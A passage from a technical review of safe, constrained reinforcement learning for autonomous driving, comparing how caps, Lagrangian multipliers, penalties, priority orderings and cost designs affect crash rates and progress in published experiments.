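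Zhang and colleagues claim that ADRC reduces violations by up to 74%. That figure matches their best setting on one task, RacecarGoal, where the policy violated the cap during 84% of training with the plain rule, 79% with PID and 20% with ADRC. ADRC's share was 20% with k_ap at 0.01, 33% at 0.1 and 70% at 1. Raising c_r from 0.1 to 0.25 increased it from 33% to 63%. ADRC beat both alternatives at every setting they tried, but it still needs tuning.

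The moving target seems to contribute more than the observer. The violation rate rose from 33% to 65% without the target, and to 54% without the observer's gain. The benefit depends on the learning algorithm. With TD3, which learns from stored experience, the three rules were within four percentage points of one another on the same task.

### Solving for the weight at every step

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) does without a running λ. Wen, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization*, set out its steps for lane keeping and for crossing an intersection. The program estimates how a small change Δ in the network's parameters would affect reward and cost, and then solves

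maximise g·Δ subject to c + b·Δ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

Here g and b are the gradients of reward and cost, and c is the current excess over the cap. The last condition limits how much the policy's choices may change in one step, and this limit, δ, is the main extra setting. The solution includes a weight on cost, which the program recalculates at each step from the current excess. There is therefore no starting λ or α to choose, and past excesses do not accumulate in the weight.

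When no permitted step reaches the cap, CPO ignores reward and reduces cost as fast as δ allows. If the cap is 1 near miss per trip and each step can remove at most 0.5, a car that starts at 5 needs eight steps to reach the cap, and CPO ignores progress during the first seven. If the cap is unattainable, CPO ignores reward at every step, so it can freeze a car just as a growing λ can.

Wen and colleagues also point out that the problem may have no solution for a batch only because the car was in a dangerous place, even though the policy behaves well elsewhere. The emergency step then slows learning. Their version runs several cars in parallel and updates the policy only from batches for which the problem has a solution. If there are none, it uses the emergency step.

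CPO aims to keep every intermediate policy close to the cap, but its estimates of g, b and c are noisy and its straight-line approximation is inexact. In *GUARD* (2023), another robot benchmark, Lagrangian methods were generally the safest. CPO-family methods sacrificed safety to keep reward close to that of unconstrained training, especially on complex robots. However, Lagrangian methods struggled to earn reward with robot arms.

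Penalty methods such as P3O (penalized proximal policy optimization) keep the weight fixed but apply it only to cost above the cap. For the merging car, any weight above 2 makes exactly 1 near miss per trip the best outcome, while a weight of 1.5 makes 2 near misses the best outcome. In theory, a weight that is too high does no harm, because the penalty vanishes as soon as the car meets the cap. With a fixed penalty on all cost, a weight that is too high can do harm.

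In practice the penalty switches on and off abruptly at the cap. With a noisy cost estimate and a factor of 100, the policy receives a large correction after one batch and none after the next. Belouadah and colleagues write that these methods need carefully tuned, often large factors, and otherwise produce policies that are over-conservative or keep violating the constraint. The designer still has to guess a weight, although a wider range of values is acceptable.

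### Normalising rewards in large driving models

Some recent driving systems are large vision-language models that read camera images and output a planned trajectory. Developers often train them with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which saves computation by not using a second network to predict future reward. The model generates a group of trajectories for the same scene, 16 in the work of Girgis and colleagues. The training program scores each trajectory, subtracts the group's average score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes trajectories with positive results more likely.

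With a cap, the program must combine reward and cost at some point. The obvious way is to calculate reward minus weighted cost for each trajectory and then normalise the total. Girgis and colleagues show that a component with weight λ_k then has an effective weight of

λ_k · σ_k / σ_S

where σ_k is the standard deviation of that component within the group and σ_S that of the combined score. This is the weight on the component after rescaling it to a standard deviation of 1, and it varies from scene to scene.

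Suppose the car often leaves the road, so training has moved the weights to 0.99 for that cost and 0.01 for reward. In a scene where all 16 trajectories stay on the road, they differ only in reward. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of 0.01, so training rewards progress as strongly as if the reward's weight were 1. The multiplier has almost no effect in such scenes, however high it is.

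Girgis and colleagues instead normalise reward and each cost separately, then apply the weights. In the same scene, reward then gets its intended weight of 0.01. But separate normalisation does not keep the trade-off between reward and cost within a scene exactly as λ sets it, whereas the usual method does. For example, leaving the road counts about twice as much when one of the 16 trajectories does it as when eight do. They acknowledge that their method does not exactly preserve the original objective, so its λ cannot serve as a fixed penalty per crash.

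They tested both versions on the NAVSIM-v2 driving benchmark with a 3-billion-parameter model. The caps limited collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving the wrong way to at most 1% of trajectories each. The table gives results for 450 difficult real scenes. The overall score is zero for any scene with a serious violation and otherwise combines progress, comfort and similar measures.

| Training | No at-fault collision | Stayed on drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
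|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| GRPO, equal fixed weights, normalised after combining | 89.1% | 62.5% | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| GRPO with caps, normalised after combining | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| GRPO with caps, normalised separately | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| PPO with caps | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.72 | 0.74 |

The training curves match the explanation. When the program normalised after combining, the multiplier for leaving the drivable area rose almost to its maximum and the weight on reward fell almost to zero. Progress still kept increasing for a long time, and the model never reached 99% compliance. With separate normalisation, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps. Collisions became more frequent at about 2,500 steps, and the weight shifted to them.

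On a small grid with lava tiles, normalising after combining had the opposite effect. The agent avoided lava almost completely, using hardly any of its 1% allowance, and reached its goal less often. The error can therefore make a policy too bold or too cautious, depending on which component varies more within each group. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains a robot arm inside a learned video simulator, also normalises reward and cost separately, with a cap of 0.2 and a multiplier step size of 0.05.

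The driving results don't settle which algorithm is better. PPO with an ordinary multiplier caused about a third as many collisions as the best GRPO version but made slower progress. It also scored slightly higher on a larger set of synthetic scenes, 0.54 against 0.52. In the difficult scenes, all the trained models exceeded the cap on leaving the drivable area. The best of them left it in 7.2% of scenes, seven times the rate the designers set for training.

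## Weighing different hazards within the cost

Most of the caps described so far limit a single number that adds several hazards together:

c = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

Each cᵢ counts one kind of hazard, such as crashes or near misses, and the component weight wᵢ sets how much that hazard adds to the total cost. The ratio between two weights determines how many near misses the car may trade for one crash, so leaving every weight at 1 makes one near miss count as much as one crash.

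### One cap on the sum

Suppose a crash costs 10, a near miss costs 1, and the cap is 0.1 per trip. Two invented policies both meet it exactly:

| Policy | Crashes per 1,000 trips | Near misses per 1,000 trips | Cost per trip | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 50 | 0.1 | 10 s |
| Q | 9 | 10 | 0.1 | 9 s |

Q has 40 fewer near misses than P, which offset its four additional crashes in the cost. Q is also faster, so training selects it even though it crashes almost twice as often.

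Doubling both weights doubles the cost of every policy, so a cap of 0.1 then admits only policies that used to cost 0.05 or less. Halving the cap would admit the same policies, but training can still proceed differently. With the plain update rule for the multiplier λ, the penalty responds four times as fast when the weights are doubled as when the cap is halved, because the excess over the cap doubles, which makes λ change twice as fast, and λ then multiplies a doubled cost.

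Raising only the crash weight changes the exchange rate between crashes and other hazards, but it also makes the cap stricter. At a weight of 20, P has a cost of 0.15 and Q has a cost of 0.19, so P now ranks above Q, but both exceed the cap. A designer who considered P acceptable and wanted to change only the exchange rate would also have to raise the cap to 0.15.

Hazards can also offset each other over time. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can violate a rule at particular steps and still keep its total cost below the threshold.

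### Separate caps

With separate caps of 5 crashes and 50 near misses per 1,000 trips, P passes and Q fails. The designer no longer has to choose a ratio, because training finds a separate multiplier for each cap. The ratio of the final multipliers is the exchange rate the caps imply. If a crash counts only as much as two near misses at that rate, at least one of the caps is probably wrong.

Separate caps also rule out good trade-offs between hazards. A policy with 4 crashes and 60 near misses fails, although many people would prefer it to P.

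*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) shows how hard it is to find fixed penalty weights for several requirements at once. Its simulated agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy above zero 99% of the time. The researchers tried seven values for each weight. With only the marker requirement, many of the seven runs succeeded. With the lava requirement added, 2 of 49 runs produced a policy that met both requirements and performed well, and with all three requirements, none of 343 did.

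Roy and colleagues recommend separate caps on costs that are 1 when an event occurs and 0 otherwise. If the program averages such a cost over all steps, the cap is the largest share of steps on which the event may happen, so a designer can choose it without a trial run. They also found that when the multipliers and the weight on reward must sum to one, as in the later driving work of Girgis and colleagues, many unmet caps leave almost no weight for the main task. To prevent this, Roy and colleagues make success a requirement too. For a merging car, that could be a minimum share of merges completed.

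*CRLLK* (Gao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used separate caps on lane deviation and collisions to train a small robot car to keep its lane. The caps were an average of 5 centimetres from the lane centre and 0.02 collisions per trip. In simulation, the version with continuous steering deviated by 3.1 centimetres and had 0.05 collisions per trip. It met the first cap but exceeded the second, which a single cap on the sum could have hidden. A version that chose from a few fixed actions exceeded both caps, with 6.6 centimetres and 0.17 collisions. Both versions did better than policies trained with a fixed reward, which deviated by about 10 centimetres and had 0.34 to 0.38 collisions per trip. The size of the excess collisions is uncertain because the study used only two training seeds and 100 test trips, over which the cap allows two collisions.

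Designers must also choose how finely to divide the hazards. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures seven kinds of violation, from collisions to weaving and jerky steering. In its experiments, removing individual constraints made the driving less balanced. But each additional cap must be justified, and a cap that no policy can meet may prevent progress on the others.

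### Priority orderings

A designer can also rank the hazards strictly, so that training first minimises crashes, then uses near misses to choose among policies with equally few crashes, and considers travel time last. This selects a policy under which the car never pulls out, because no amount of progress can justify even a tiny increase in crashes. Practical versions therefore stop trying to reduce each hazard once it is low enough, which means the designer still has to set a cap for each one.

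Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to recorded driving from MetaDrive in *LexiSafe*. Their program first reduces the crash cost until it meets its cap, then reduces the speeding cost while keeping the crash cost within its cap, and finally raises the reward. For comparison, they also subtracted a weighted sum of the two costs from the reward, with a speeding weight of 1 and crash weights of 10, 100, 1,000 and 5,000. The ranked version met both caps, but none of the weighted versions did so reliably, and raising the crash weight did not reliably reduce violations.

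This is only weak evidence for ranking. In theory, a large enough crash weight should produce very few crashes, so the failure at a weight of 5,000 suggests that the program had trouble learning from recorded data with such large penalties. The driving experiment also didn't compare ranking with separate, unranked caps. The program met both caps whichever cost came first, so the experiment never tested a case where the caps conflicted and the order mattered.

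When a program optimises ranked rules one level at a time, it can settle on a solution that is good for the top rule but leaves no good options for the others. *Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) starts with an ordinary weighted sum and gradually shrinks the weights of the lower rules. The lower rules help guide the search early on, and the strict order holds in the limit. The method beat level-by-level optimisation in a driving case study.

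A designer may also rank only some pairs of rules. *PoSafeNet* (2026) uses such a partial order and puts obstacle avoidance and lane boundaries above staying near the centre line and keeping a steady speed. The car follows the lower rules only when they do not interfere with the higher ones.

| Method | What the designer sets | Which trades it allows |
|---|---|---|
| One cap on the sum | The ratios between the weights, and one cap | Any hazard for any other, at the ratio of their weights |
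| Separate caps | One cap per hazard | None beyond the room left under each cap |
| Priority order | A ranking, and usually a cap per hazard | Any increase in a lower hazard to bring a higher one within its cap |

### What the cost signal counts

Each weight multiplies a measurement, so even well-chosen weights can fail if the measurement is poor. The simplest signal is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. It needs no model of traffic and is hard to dispute, but it treats a scrape in a car park like a fatal collision. It also assigns the same cost to missing a cyclist by a hand's width as to leaving two metres, so the policy learns that small gaps are dangerous only from trips on which it hits something.

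Near-miss measures provide feedback earlier. A common one adds a cost when the time to collision falls below a threshold such as two seconds. A car closing at 5 metres per second on a queue 10 metres ahead has the same time to collision as one closing at 20 metres per second from 40 metres, but the slower car can stop by braking gently, at 1.25 metres per second squared, while the faster one needs 5. A threshold strict enough for the faster car therefore penalises ordinary driving in queues, and the policy may learn to avoid dense traffic.

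Time to collision can also miss danger. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, describe a simulated car behind a cyclist on a two-way road with congested oncoming traffic. The time to collision starts at 3.2 seconds. It becomes infinite when the car steers slightly to the side, because the two paths no longer cross. The car then overtakes with an uncomfortably small gap. A cost based on time to collision would have fallen to zero just before the most dangerous part of the manoeuvre.

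Multiplying the probability of a collision by its severity addresses both problems in principle. A likely scrape and an unlikely fatal crash then have comparable costs, and passing close to a cyclist has a cost if the cyclist might swerve. However, wherever the prediction model underestimates a risk, the policy can collect reward at no apparent cost, and training will lead it to do so. The product also assigns the same cost to a 10% chance of a collision with severity 0.1 and a 1% chance of one with severity 1, which not everyone accepts.

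### Why a cap of zero still leaves violations

If the cost is never negative, a cap of zero on its average allows no violations on any trip, but in practice, trained policies still have some crashes.

One reason is that the multiplier λ can no longer fall, because the measured cost is never below a cap of zero. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) make this point and replace the multiplier with a budget for the task's own cost. This budget is added in the objective rather than multiplied, so a large budget does not enlarge the policy updates as a large λ does.

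A huge λ also adds no penalty when a batch contains no violations, which is the case for most batches once crashes are rare. Even when a crash occurs, the learning algorithm has to work out which of many earlier decisions caused it. *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the sequel to SafeRL-Kit, reports that with a cap near zero, policies often either stop improving or keep exceeding the cap.

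*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) tested possible remedies on simulated robots that had to avoid marked hazard areas. CPO and PPO with a multiplier both brought the average cost down to 0.5 when that was the cap, but both still had violations with a cap of 0. The researchers then tried negative caps, which no policy can meet. With a cap of −1, CPO had no violations but lost much of its reward, as expected of an algorithm that ignores reward whenever it can't meet the cap. PPO with a multiplier behaved about the same as with a cap of 0.

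They next replaced the 0-or-1 cost with one that charges the robot for every step towards the nearest hazard:

c = max(previous distance − current distance, 0)

CPO quickly stopped violating the constraint but again lost reward. PPO with a multiplier came close to zero violations and kept a satisfactory reward. How well a cost function works can therefore depend on the algorithm. On a road, this cost function would also penalize a car for pulling up behind other cars at a red light.

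### Searching for a cost function

He and colleagues automated the search for something better. AutoCost keeps the original 0-or-1 cost and adds a second cost from a tiny neural network with 41 adjustable numbers, which sees only the sensors that detect hazards. The search works like breeding:

1. Create 50 random versions of the added cost.
2. Train one CPO policy and one PPO policy with each version, under a cap of zero.
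3. Rank the versions by how many real violations the trained policies have, and keep the best 10%. If more than 10% reach zero, keep those with the highest reward.
4. Make new versions by randomly changing the survivors, and repeat.

The paper shows seven rounds, about 700 training runs in total. No version reached zero violations in the first round, but the number that did rose over the later rounds.

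The researchers chose the best version and reused it without changes. With a simple point robot, it eliminated violations for both algorithms on the original task and on three new ones, which involved pushing a box or avoiding pillars. It also worked for a wheeled robot. With a four-legged robot, only PPO both learned the task and reached zero violations, since CPO never learned to earn reward. The policies generally earned less reward than those trained without the added cost.

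The added cost acts as a safety margin because it penalizes the robot for being next to a hazard. Neither algorithm brought the combined cost down to its cap of zero. The robots kept entering the margin but no longer entered the hazards. Tripling the size of the hazards by hand also eliminated violations, but the robots earned much less reward. Smaller enlargements did not eliminate violations.

Developers of driving policies can use a margin, but the evidence for it comes from robots among fixed obstacles. Other vehicles move, and a generous margin around each one could leave no gap to merge into on a busy ramp. "Zero violations" also means only that none were observed. Even 1,000 test trips without a crash are statistically compatible with a crash rate of up to about 0.3% per trip.

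### SafeRL-Kit's comparison in driving

Zhang and colleagues designed SafeRL-Kit in 2022 for tasks where any violation is unacceptable. In their MetaDrive test, the car drove through traffic at twice the original density, and each step in which it collided or was off the road added 1 to the cost. The table combines these results with those from the driving task in their 2023 paper.

| Method | Success rate, 2022 | Unsafe steps per trip, 2022 | Share of unsafe steps, 2023 |
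|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | – | – | 3.8% |
| Recovery RL: a second policy takes over when predicted risk is high | 78% | 14.2 | 2.8% |
| Safety Layer: makes the smallest change to the action that should avoid a violation | 73% | 12.9 | 2.6% |
| One multiplier | 74% | 9.2 | 1.9% |
| A separate multiplier for each state | 68% | 3.3 | 0.7% |
| Fixed penalty on cost above the cap | 73% | 4.3 | – |
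| Fixed penalty, then repeated corrections to the action | – | – | 0.9% |

No method eliminated unsafe steps, and the method with the fewest still averaged more than three per trip and had the lowest success rate. Zhang and colleagues attribute Safety Layer's weak results to its linear cost model and one-step lookahead. They think errors in Recovery RL's risk estimates hurt its performance.

The fixed penalty performed nearly as well as separate multipliers and was easier to tune. The learning curves hardly changed with penalty factors of 5 or more, whereas methods with multipliers could perform much worse when the multiplier's step size was too large. Belouadah and colleagues, by contrast, found such penalties hard to set.

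The cap in these tests was above zero, and most methods set it at 0.1 on the discounted cost ahead of the car. The 2023 paper argues that this makes the car plan at least 100 steps ahead. A violation that is certain to happen 100 steps away does exceed the cap, with a discounted cost of 0.37. But a 10% chance of a single unsafe step now has an expected discounted cost of exactly 0.1, so the cap permits it.

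### An ethical cost

Li and Okhrin use a cost with several components to decide how the car should distribute risk between its own occupants and everyone else. They trained policies in MetaDrive on 1,300 traffic scenes from the Waymo dataset and tested them on 75 others. For every nearby road user, the program estimates the probability of a collision and the harm to each side, then multiplies the probability by the harm to get the risk.

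The harm formula comes from Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, who fitted it to US crash data. It estimates the probability of a serious injury as

H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_a))

Here Δv is the effective impact speed for one party, and the lighter party has the larger Δv. Li and Okhrin set c₀ to 4.457, c₁ to 0.177, and c_a to 0.244 for a side impact or −0.431 for a rear impact. Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car hits a stationary 75-kilogram pedestrian at 14 metres per second, or 50 km/h. Then Δv is 13.3 metres per second for the pedestrian and 0.7 for the car. With the side-impact value, the harm is 0.14 for the pedestrian and 0.016 for the car's occupants.

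Geisslinger and colleagues fitted one curve for vehicle occupants and another for pedestrians and cyclists. Li and Okhrin list only one set of coefficients, which would give a pedestrian the same chance of serious injury as a car occupant at the same Δv.

The collision probability has a weakness too. It is zero unless the predicted outlines of the two road users overlap, so a predicted gap of 30 centimetres counts as no risk. When the outlines overlap, the value depends on the distance between their centres. For two cars 4.5 metres long, one behind the other, with predicted centres 4 metres apart and a standard deviation of 1 metre, the formula gives a probability of 0.03%, even though their predicted outlines overlap. The program uses the highest risk along the planned path, which helps if the outlines overlap more at a later step.

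From these estimates, the program calculates

cost = 3.33 × average risk + 3.33 × inequality + 3.33 × (worst harm)^γ

The average risk covers everyone, including the car's own occupants. Inequality is the average difference in risk between two road users. The last term is the most severe possible harm, regardless of its probability. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that each principle corrects another, since minimising average risk alone could leave one person in great danger. A second version of the policy protects only the car's own occupants, and its cost is 10 times their average risk.

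Worst harm can make up most of the cost even though the three principles have equal weights. In the example, if the car has a 2% chance of hitting the pedestrian, average risk adds 0.005 to the cost and inequality adds 0.008. With γ = 1, worst harm adds 0.45, or 97% of the total. With γ = 2, its share is still 82%. Li and Okhrin do not list the value of γ they used. They report that the cost is close to zero at most steps, so the worst-harm term presumably applies only when a collision is predicted.

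Equal weights on average risk and inequality can also reward the car for endangering someone without making anyone else safer. A small increase in the risk to the safest person raises the average, but it reduces inequality by twice as much, so the total cost falls if the worst harm stays the same. Setting the weight on inequality to at most half the weight on average risk prevents this.

The table shows the full method's average risks in the test scenes. The policy without a risk cost still had crash penalties in its reward.

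| Version | Cap | Risk to own occupants | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | – | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Protects own occupants | 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Protects everyone | 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Protects own occupants | 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.157 |
| Protects everyone | 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Protects own occupants | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.119 |
| Protects everyone | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.099 |

The ethical version had the lower risk to others at all three caps and the lower risk to its own occupants at two of them. Li and Okhrin conclude that considerate driving also protects the car. But the same cap is much stricter for the ethical version. In the pedestrian example, its cost is more than 100 times that of the selfish version with γ = 1, and more than 20 times with γ = 2. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the tighter limit rather than concern for others.

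The ethical version's advantage also depended on the learning algorithm. The full method replays rare dangerous moments more often during training and gives the policy a memory of recent traffic. When the researchers removed either feature, the ethical version had a higher risk to others than the selfish version in five of six comparisons. Including a risk cost mattered more than whom it covered. When the researchers subtracted the cost from the reward, risk to others fell from 0.398 to 0.164 with the selfish cost and to 0.158 with the ethical one.

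The averages combine all other road users, so they do not show whether pedestrians and cyclists benefited as much as drivers. The main evidence for cyclists is the overtaking scene, in which the ethical car stayed behind the cyclist and kept its distance. Li and Okhrin say that designers could protect vulnerable people more by giving them extra weight, but did not test this. They also do not explain or vary the weights of 3.33, so the experiment cannot show which of the three principles produced the result. Converting every harm to money would be one way to justify such weights.

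They left out two other principles from Geisslinger and colleagues' work. One gives less weight to risks that people create themselves, for example by breaking traffic rules. The other rules out any manoeuvre above a maximum acceptable risk if a safer one exists.

The reward also penalizes crashes. The policy loses 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and gains 25 for reaching its destination. Even the selfish version is therefore penalized for hitting others, and the component weights alone do not determine how much a crash matters. When the multiplier is near zero, the reward penalties determine this instead, and the penalty for hitting a pedestrian is one and a half times the penalty for hitting a vehicle, although the cost is meant to treat all road users equally. Leaving the road also loses 15 points, so a car that must either hit another vehicle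 or swerve onto an empty verge loses less reward by hitting the vehicle.

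## Driving experiments that vary the cap or the weights

In theory, a tighter cap or a heavier crash penalty lowers the cost and slows the car down. Researchers can test this by varying only the cap or the penalty and training several policies at each value. Few driving studies do this. Most train several algorithms under one cap, which helps a designer choose an algorithm but gives little guidance on where to set the cap.

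### Four caps for a ramp merge

Li and colleagues normally derive the cap from the user's risk preference, but they also trained their merging policy with fixed caps of 0.1, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001, using five random seeds. Large caps made training unstable and raised the average cost substantially, while small caps slowed training. The average reward hardly changed, and both cost and reward were best at 0.01. Li and colleagues conclude that a designer can tune the cap for safety without affecting the reward.

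Li and colleagues do not publish how much each event adds to the cost. *Adaptive Constraint Regulation for Human Preference-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning of On-Ramp Merging* (2026), a later paper from the same university with nearly the same method, adds 2 for a crash, 0.3 when another vehicle occupies the target lane and 0.2 for failing to merge before the road ends. If Li and colleagues used similar values, a cap of 0.01 would allow about one crash in 200 merges, or one decision beside an occupied lane in 30 merges. The loosest cap would allow one crash in 20 merges, and the tightest would allow one in 2,000.

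The cap itself cannot explain why the reward was best at 0.01. Any policy that meets a cap of 0.01 also meets a cap of 0.1, so the best reward available under the looser cap is at least as high. If training under 0.1 produced a lower reward, it failed to find the best policy. The sweep therefore measures how well this algorithm learns under each cap rather than the trade-off between safety and progress.

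### Why the trade-off did not appear

The cost in this task includes a penalty for failing to make progress. With the later paper's values, a car that never merges has a cost of at least 0.2 per trip, which is at least twenty times the cap of 0.01. A tight cap therefore pushes the car to merge as well as to avoid crashes. If the cost counted only hazards, the car could meet a tight cap by waiting on the ramp.

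The reward is also a poor measure of delay. In the later paper, the car earns 5 points for merging, 10 for reaching its goal and 0.1 per decision for keeping close to the traffic's speed. On a 12-second trip with two decisions a second, the speed term adds at most 2.4 points to the other 15. A car that takes a second longer but keeps pace with the traffic gains another 0.2 points. Two policies can therefore earn nearly the same reward although one merges noticeably later. Li and colleagues plot only reward and cost for each cap, without merging times or crashes.

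A further reason is the shield. Before the car acts, a program predicts its motion over the next five steps. If the chosen lane change would lead to a collision, or if the car would stay level with a vehicle that blocks the target lane, the program makes it slow down instead. The shield was active throughout the sweep. Li and colleagues tested its effect separately, with 400 trips per version. The results for dense traffic are:

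| Version | Average cost | Crashes in 400 trips | Time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, no shield | 0.44 | 4 | 11.6 s |
| Cap only | 0.23 | 1 | 12.1 s |
| Cap and shield | 0.02 | 4 | 12.3 s |
| Cap, shield and better value estimates | 0.02 | 1 | 11.9 s |

The expected trade-off appears here, but it is small. Adding the cap halved the cost and delayed the merge by half a second. Adding the shield then removed about nine tenths of the remaining cost and delayed the merge by another quarter of a second. Because the shield left little cost for the cap to remove, tightening the cap could reduce progress only slightly. A sweep without the shield would have been a better test of the cap.

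The last version estimates future reward and cost from several steps of experience instead of one. This change let it merge almost half a second sooner at the same average cost, which removed most of the delay that the cap and shield had added.

The published settings suggest why small caps slowed training. The multiplier λ starts at 1 and has a step size of 0.0001, so each update can lower it by at most 0.0001 times the cap. If the program updates λ once for each of the half a million training steps, λ can fall by up to 5 over the whole run under a cap of 0.1, but by only 0.05 under a cap of 0.001. With the tightest cap, any weight that λ gains while the car still merges badly stays almost until the end. With the loosest, λ can drop to zero, and the car then trains as if it had no cap, which fits the higher and less stable cost. (This estimate assumes the plain update rule. With Adam, λ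 could fall much faster.)

### Penalties for a left turn

*Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019) varied penalty weights instead of a cap. A simulated car had to turn left at a junction without traffic lights while another car and a pedestrian crossed its path. It earned 1 point for completing the turn. The researchers varied the collision penalty between 1 and 5 points and the penalty for each action between 0 and 0.05 points, then plotted each trained policy's collision rate against its average crossing time. They tested policies in 10,000 simulated trips but report no repeated training runs, so some of the differences between settings may be due to chance in training.

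Varying the collision penalty produced a trade-off between safety and speed, but the usable range was narrow. A penalty of 1.5 gave the safest policy that was no slower than a car choosing at random among safe actions. With a penalty of 5, the car never left its starting position.

With 1 point for the turn and −5 for a crash, driving scores better than staying put as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. One of the policies trained with these rewards crashed on only about 1 percent of trips, so the car that stayed put would have scored far more by driving the same way. It likely stayed put because an untrained car crashes on more than one trip in six and stops driving before it learns to drive well. Distelzweig and colleagues trained cars with a similar ratio of crash penalty to goal reward, and theirs kept driving. The largest usable penalty therefore depends on how the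 car learns as well as on the sizes of the rewards and penalties.

Bouton and colleagues then added a shield. Before training, a program calculated the highest possible probability of completing the turn without a collision for every situation and action. The car could choose only actions for which this probability exceeded 99.99 percent. If there were none, it took the safest action. For the combined task, the program checked the other car and the pedestrian separately and braked hard if no action was safe for both. The table compares this version with a policy trained on the reward alone.

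| Other road users | Reward only | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian | 0.63% crashes, 22.7 steps | No crashes, 17.2 steps |
| One car | 0.20% crashes, 14.8 steps | No crashes, 22.4 steps |
| Both | 0.96% crashes, 22.2 steps | No crashes, 28.5 steps |

When another car was present, the shielded car was safer but slower than the unshielded one. It took about 50 percent more time with only the other car and 28 percent more with both the other car and a pedestrian. With only a pedestrian, the shielded car was both safer and faster, presumably because the unshielded car had not learned to handle pedestrians well and had room to improve in both safety and speed.

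When the researchers varied the penalties for the shielded car as well, it reached combinations of safety and speed that no penalty had produced without the shield. They take this as an argument against tuning rewards. But the shield also used a model of how pedestrians and other cars move, while the unshielded policy had to learn this from experience. Part of the shielded car's advantage may come from that model, and the advantage would shrink if real pedestrians behaved differently.

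### Smaller and less direct sweeps

On a much simpler task, Gao and colleagues found the trade-off that theory predicts. They trained their small lane-keeping car with caps of 5 and 7.5 centimetres on its average distance from the lane centre. Under the tighter cap, the car stayed closer to the centre but steered left and right more often and covered a shorter total distance. The evidence consists of learning curves and the actions from one test trip. In the main tests, the same version of the algorithm still exceeded the tighter cap. The researchers did not compare collisions under different caps.

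Li and Okhrin's results at three caps also form a small sweep. With the cost that covers everyone, loosening the cap increased the risk to other road users. With the cost that covers only the car's own occupants, risk to others was highest at the middle cap, so a designer who had tried only the two looser caps would have concluded that loosening the cap makes other people safer.

*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) varies a related setting, the reference rate for how often a teacher intervenes while a car learns to change lanes. Rates of 0.1, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001 all led to a low average cost, but the reward differed and was highest at 0.05. Li and colleagues found the reverse, with the cost varying and the reward staying the same. The two results do not conflict, because an intervention rate limits how much help the learner gets, not how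 much harm is acceptable. They show that a setting can strongly affect one measure and barely affect the other, so a sweep has to report both.

The effect of a cap can also depend on the algorithm. The best example comes from outside driving. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated robot hands play the piano, tested two algorithms, CPO and CUP, under four limits on the hands' power use, from 4.32 to 144, with three seeds per limit. With CPO, the two strictest limits led to less accurate playing, as expected, but with CUP, the loosest limit led to the least accurate playing. Both algorithms still exceeded the strictest limit at the end of training.

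A weight can lose its influence when another term in the reward does the same job. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) trained simulated traffic on 10,000 recorded scenes from the Waymo dataset. It set the penalties for colliding and for leaving the road at 0.75 each by default and varied the weights on reaching the goal and on driving like a human. The human-likeness term uses a model trained on human driving to score how likely a human would be to take each action. With this term in place, removing the goal reward did not reduce performance, since human drivers also move towards a destination. The ratio of the collision penalty to the goal reward, which sets the acceptable crash rate in simpler rewards, therefore no longer does so here.

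There is less evidence on the component weights within a cost. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) assigns a cost of 10 to every collision, road departure, route departure or instance of driving on the wrong side of the road in the SMARTS driving simulator. It warns that giving milder violations a lower cost invites reward hacking, especially when the car needs a series of actions to avoid a collision. For example, a car might learn to leave the road whenever a crash threatens, because this has a lower cost, and never learn the longer manoeuvre that avoids both. But equal weights also have a drawback, because they penalise driving onto an empty verge as heavily as a collision.

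### Five algorithms under one cost function

Keswani and Bhattacharyya kept the cost function fixed and varied the algorithm. They trained each algorithm with four seeds for 3.84 million steps and tested it on 1,000 scenes. A crash or a road departure added 2 to the cost. The last row of the table comes from replaying the recorded drivers' behavior.

| Algorithm | Cost, Waymo | Success, Waymo | Left the road, Waymo | Cost, nuPlan | Success, nuPlan |
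|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 | 88% | 16% | 3.26 | 79% |
| PPO with a multiplier | 2.03 | 81% | 20% | 1.57 | 72% |
| TRPO with PID control | 1.15 | 67% | 36% | 2.49 | 52% |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 | 82% | 22% | 1.56 | 92% |
| P3O | 1.96 | 89% | 12% | 3.24 | 78% |
| Recorded drivers | 0.16 | 100% | 2% | 0.07 | 100% |

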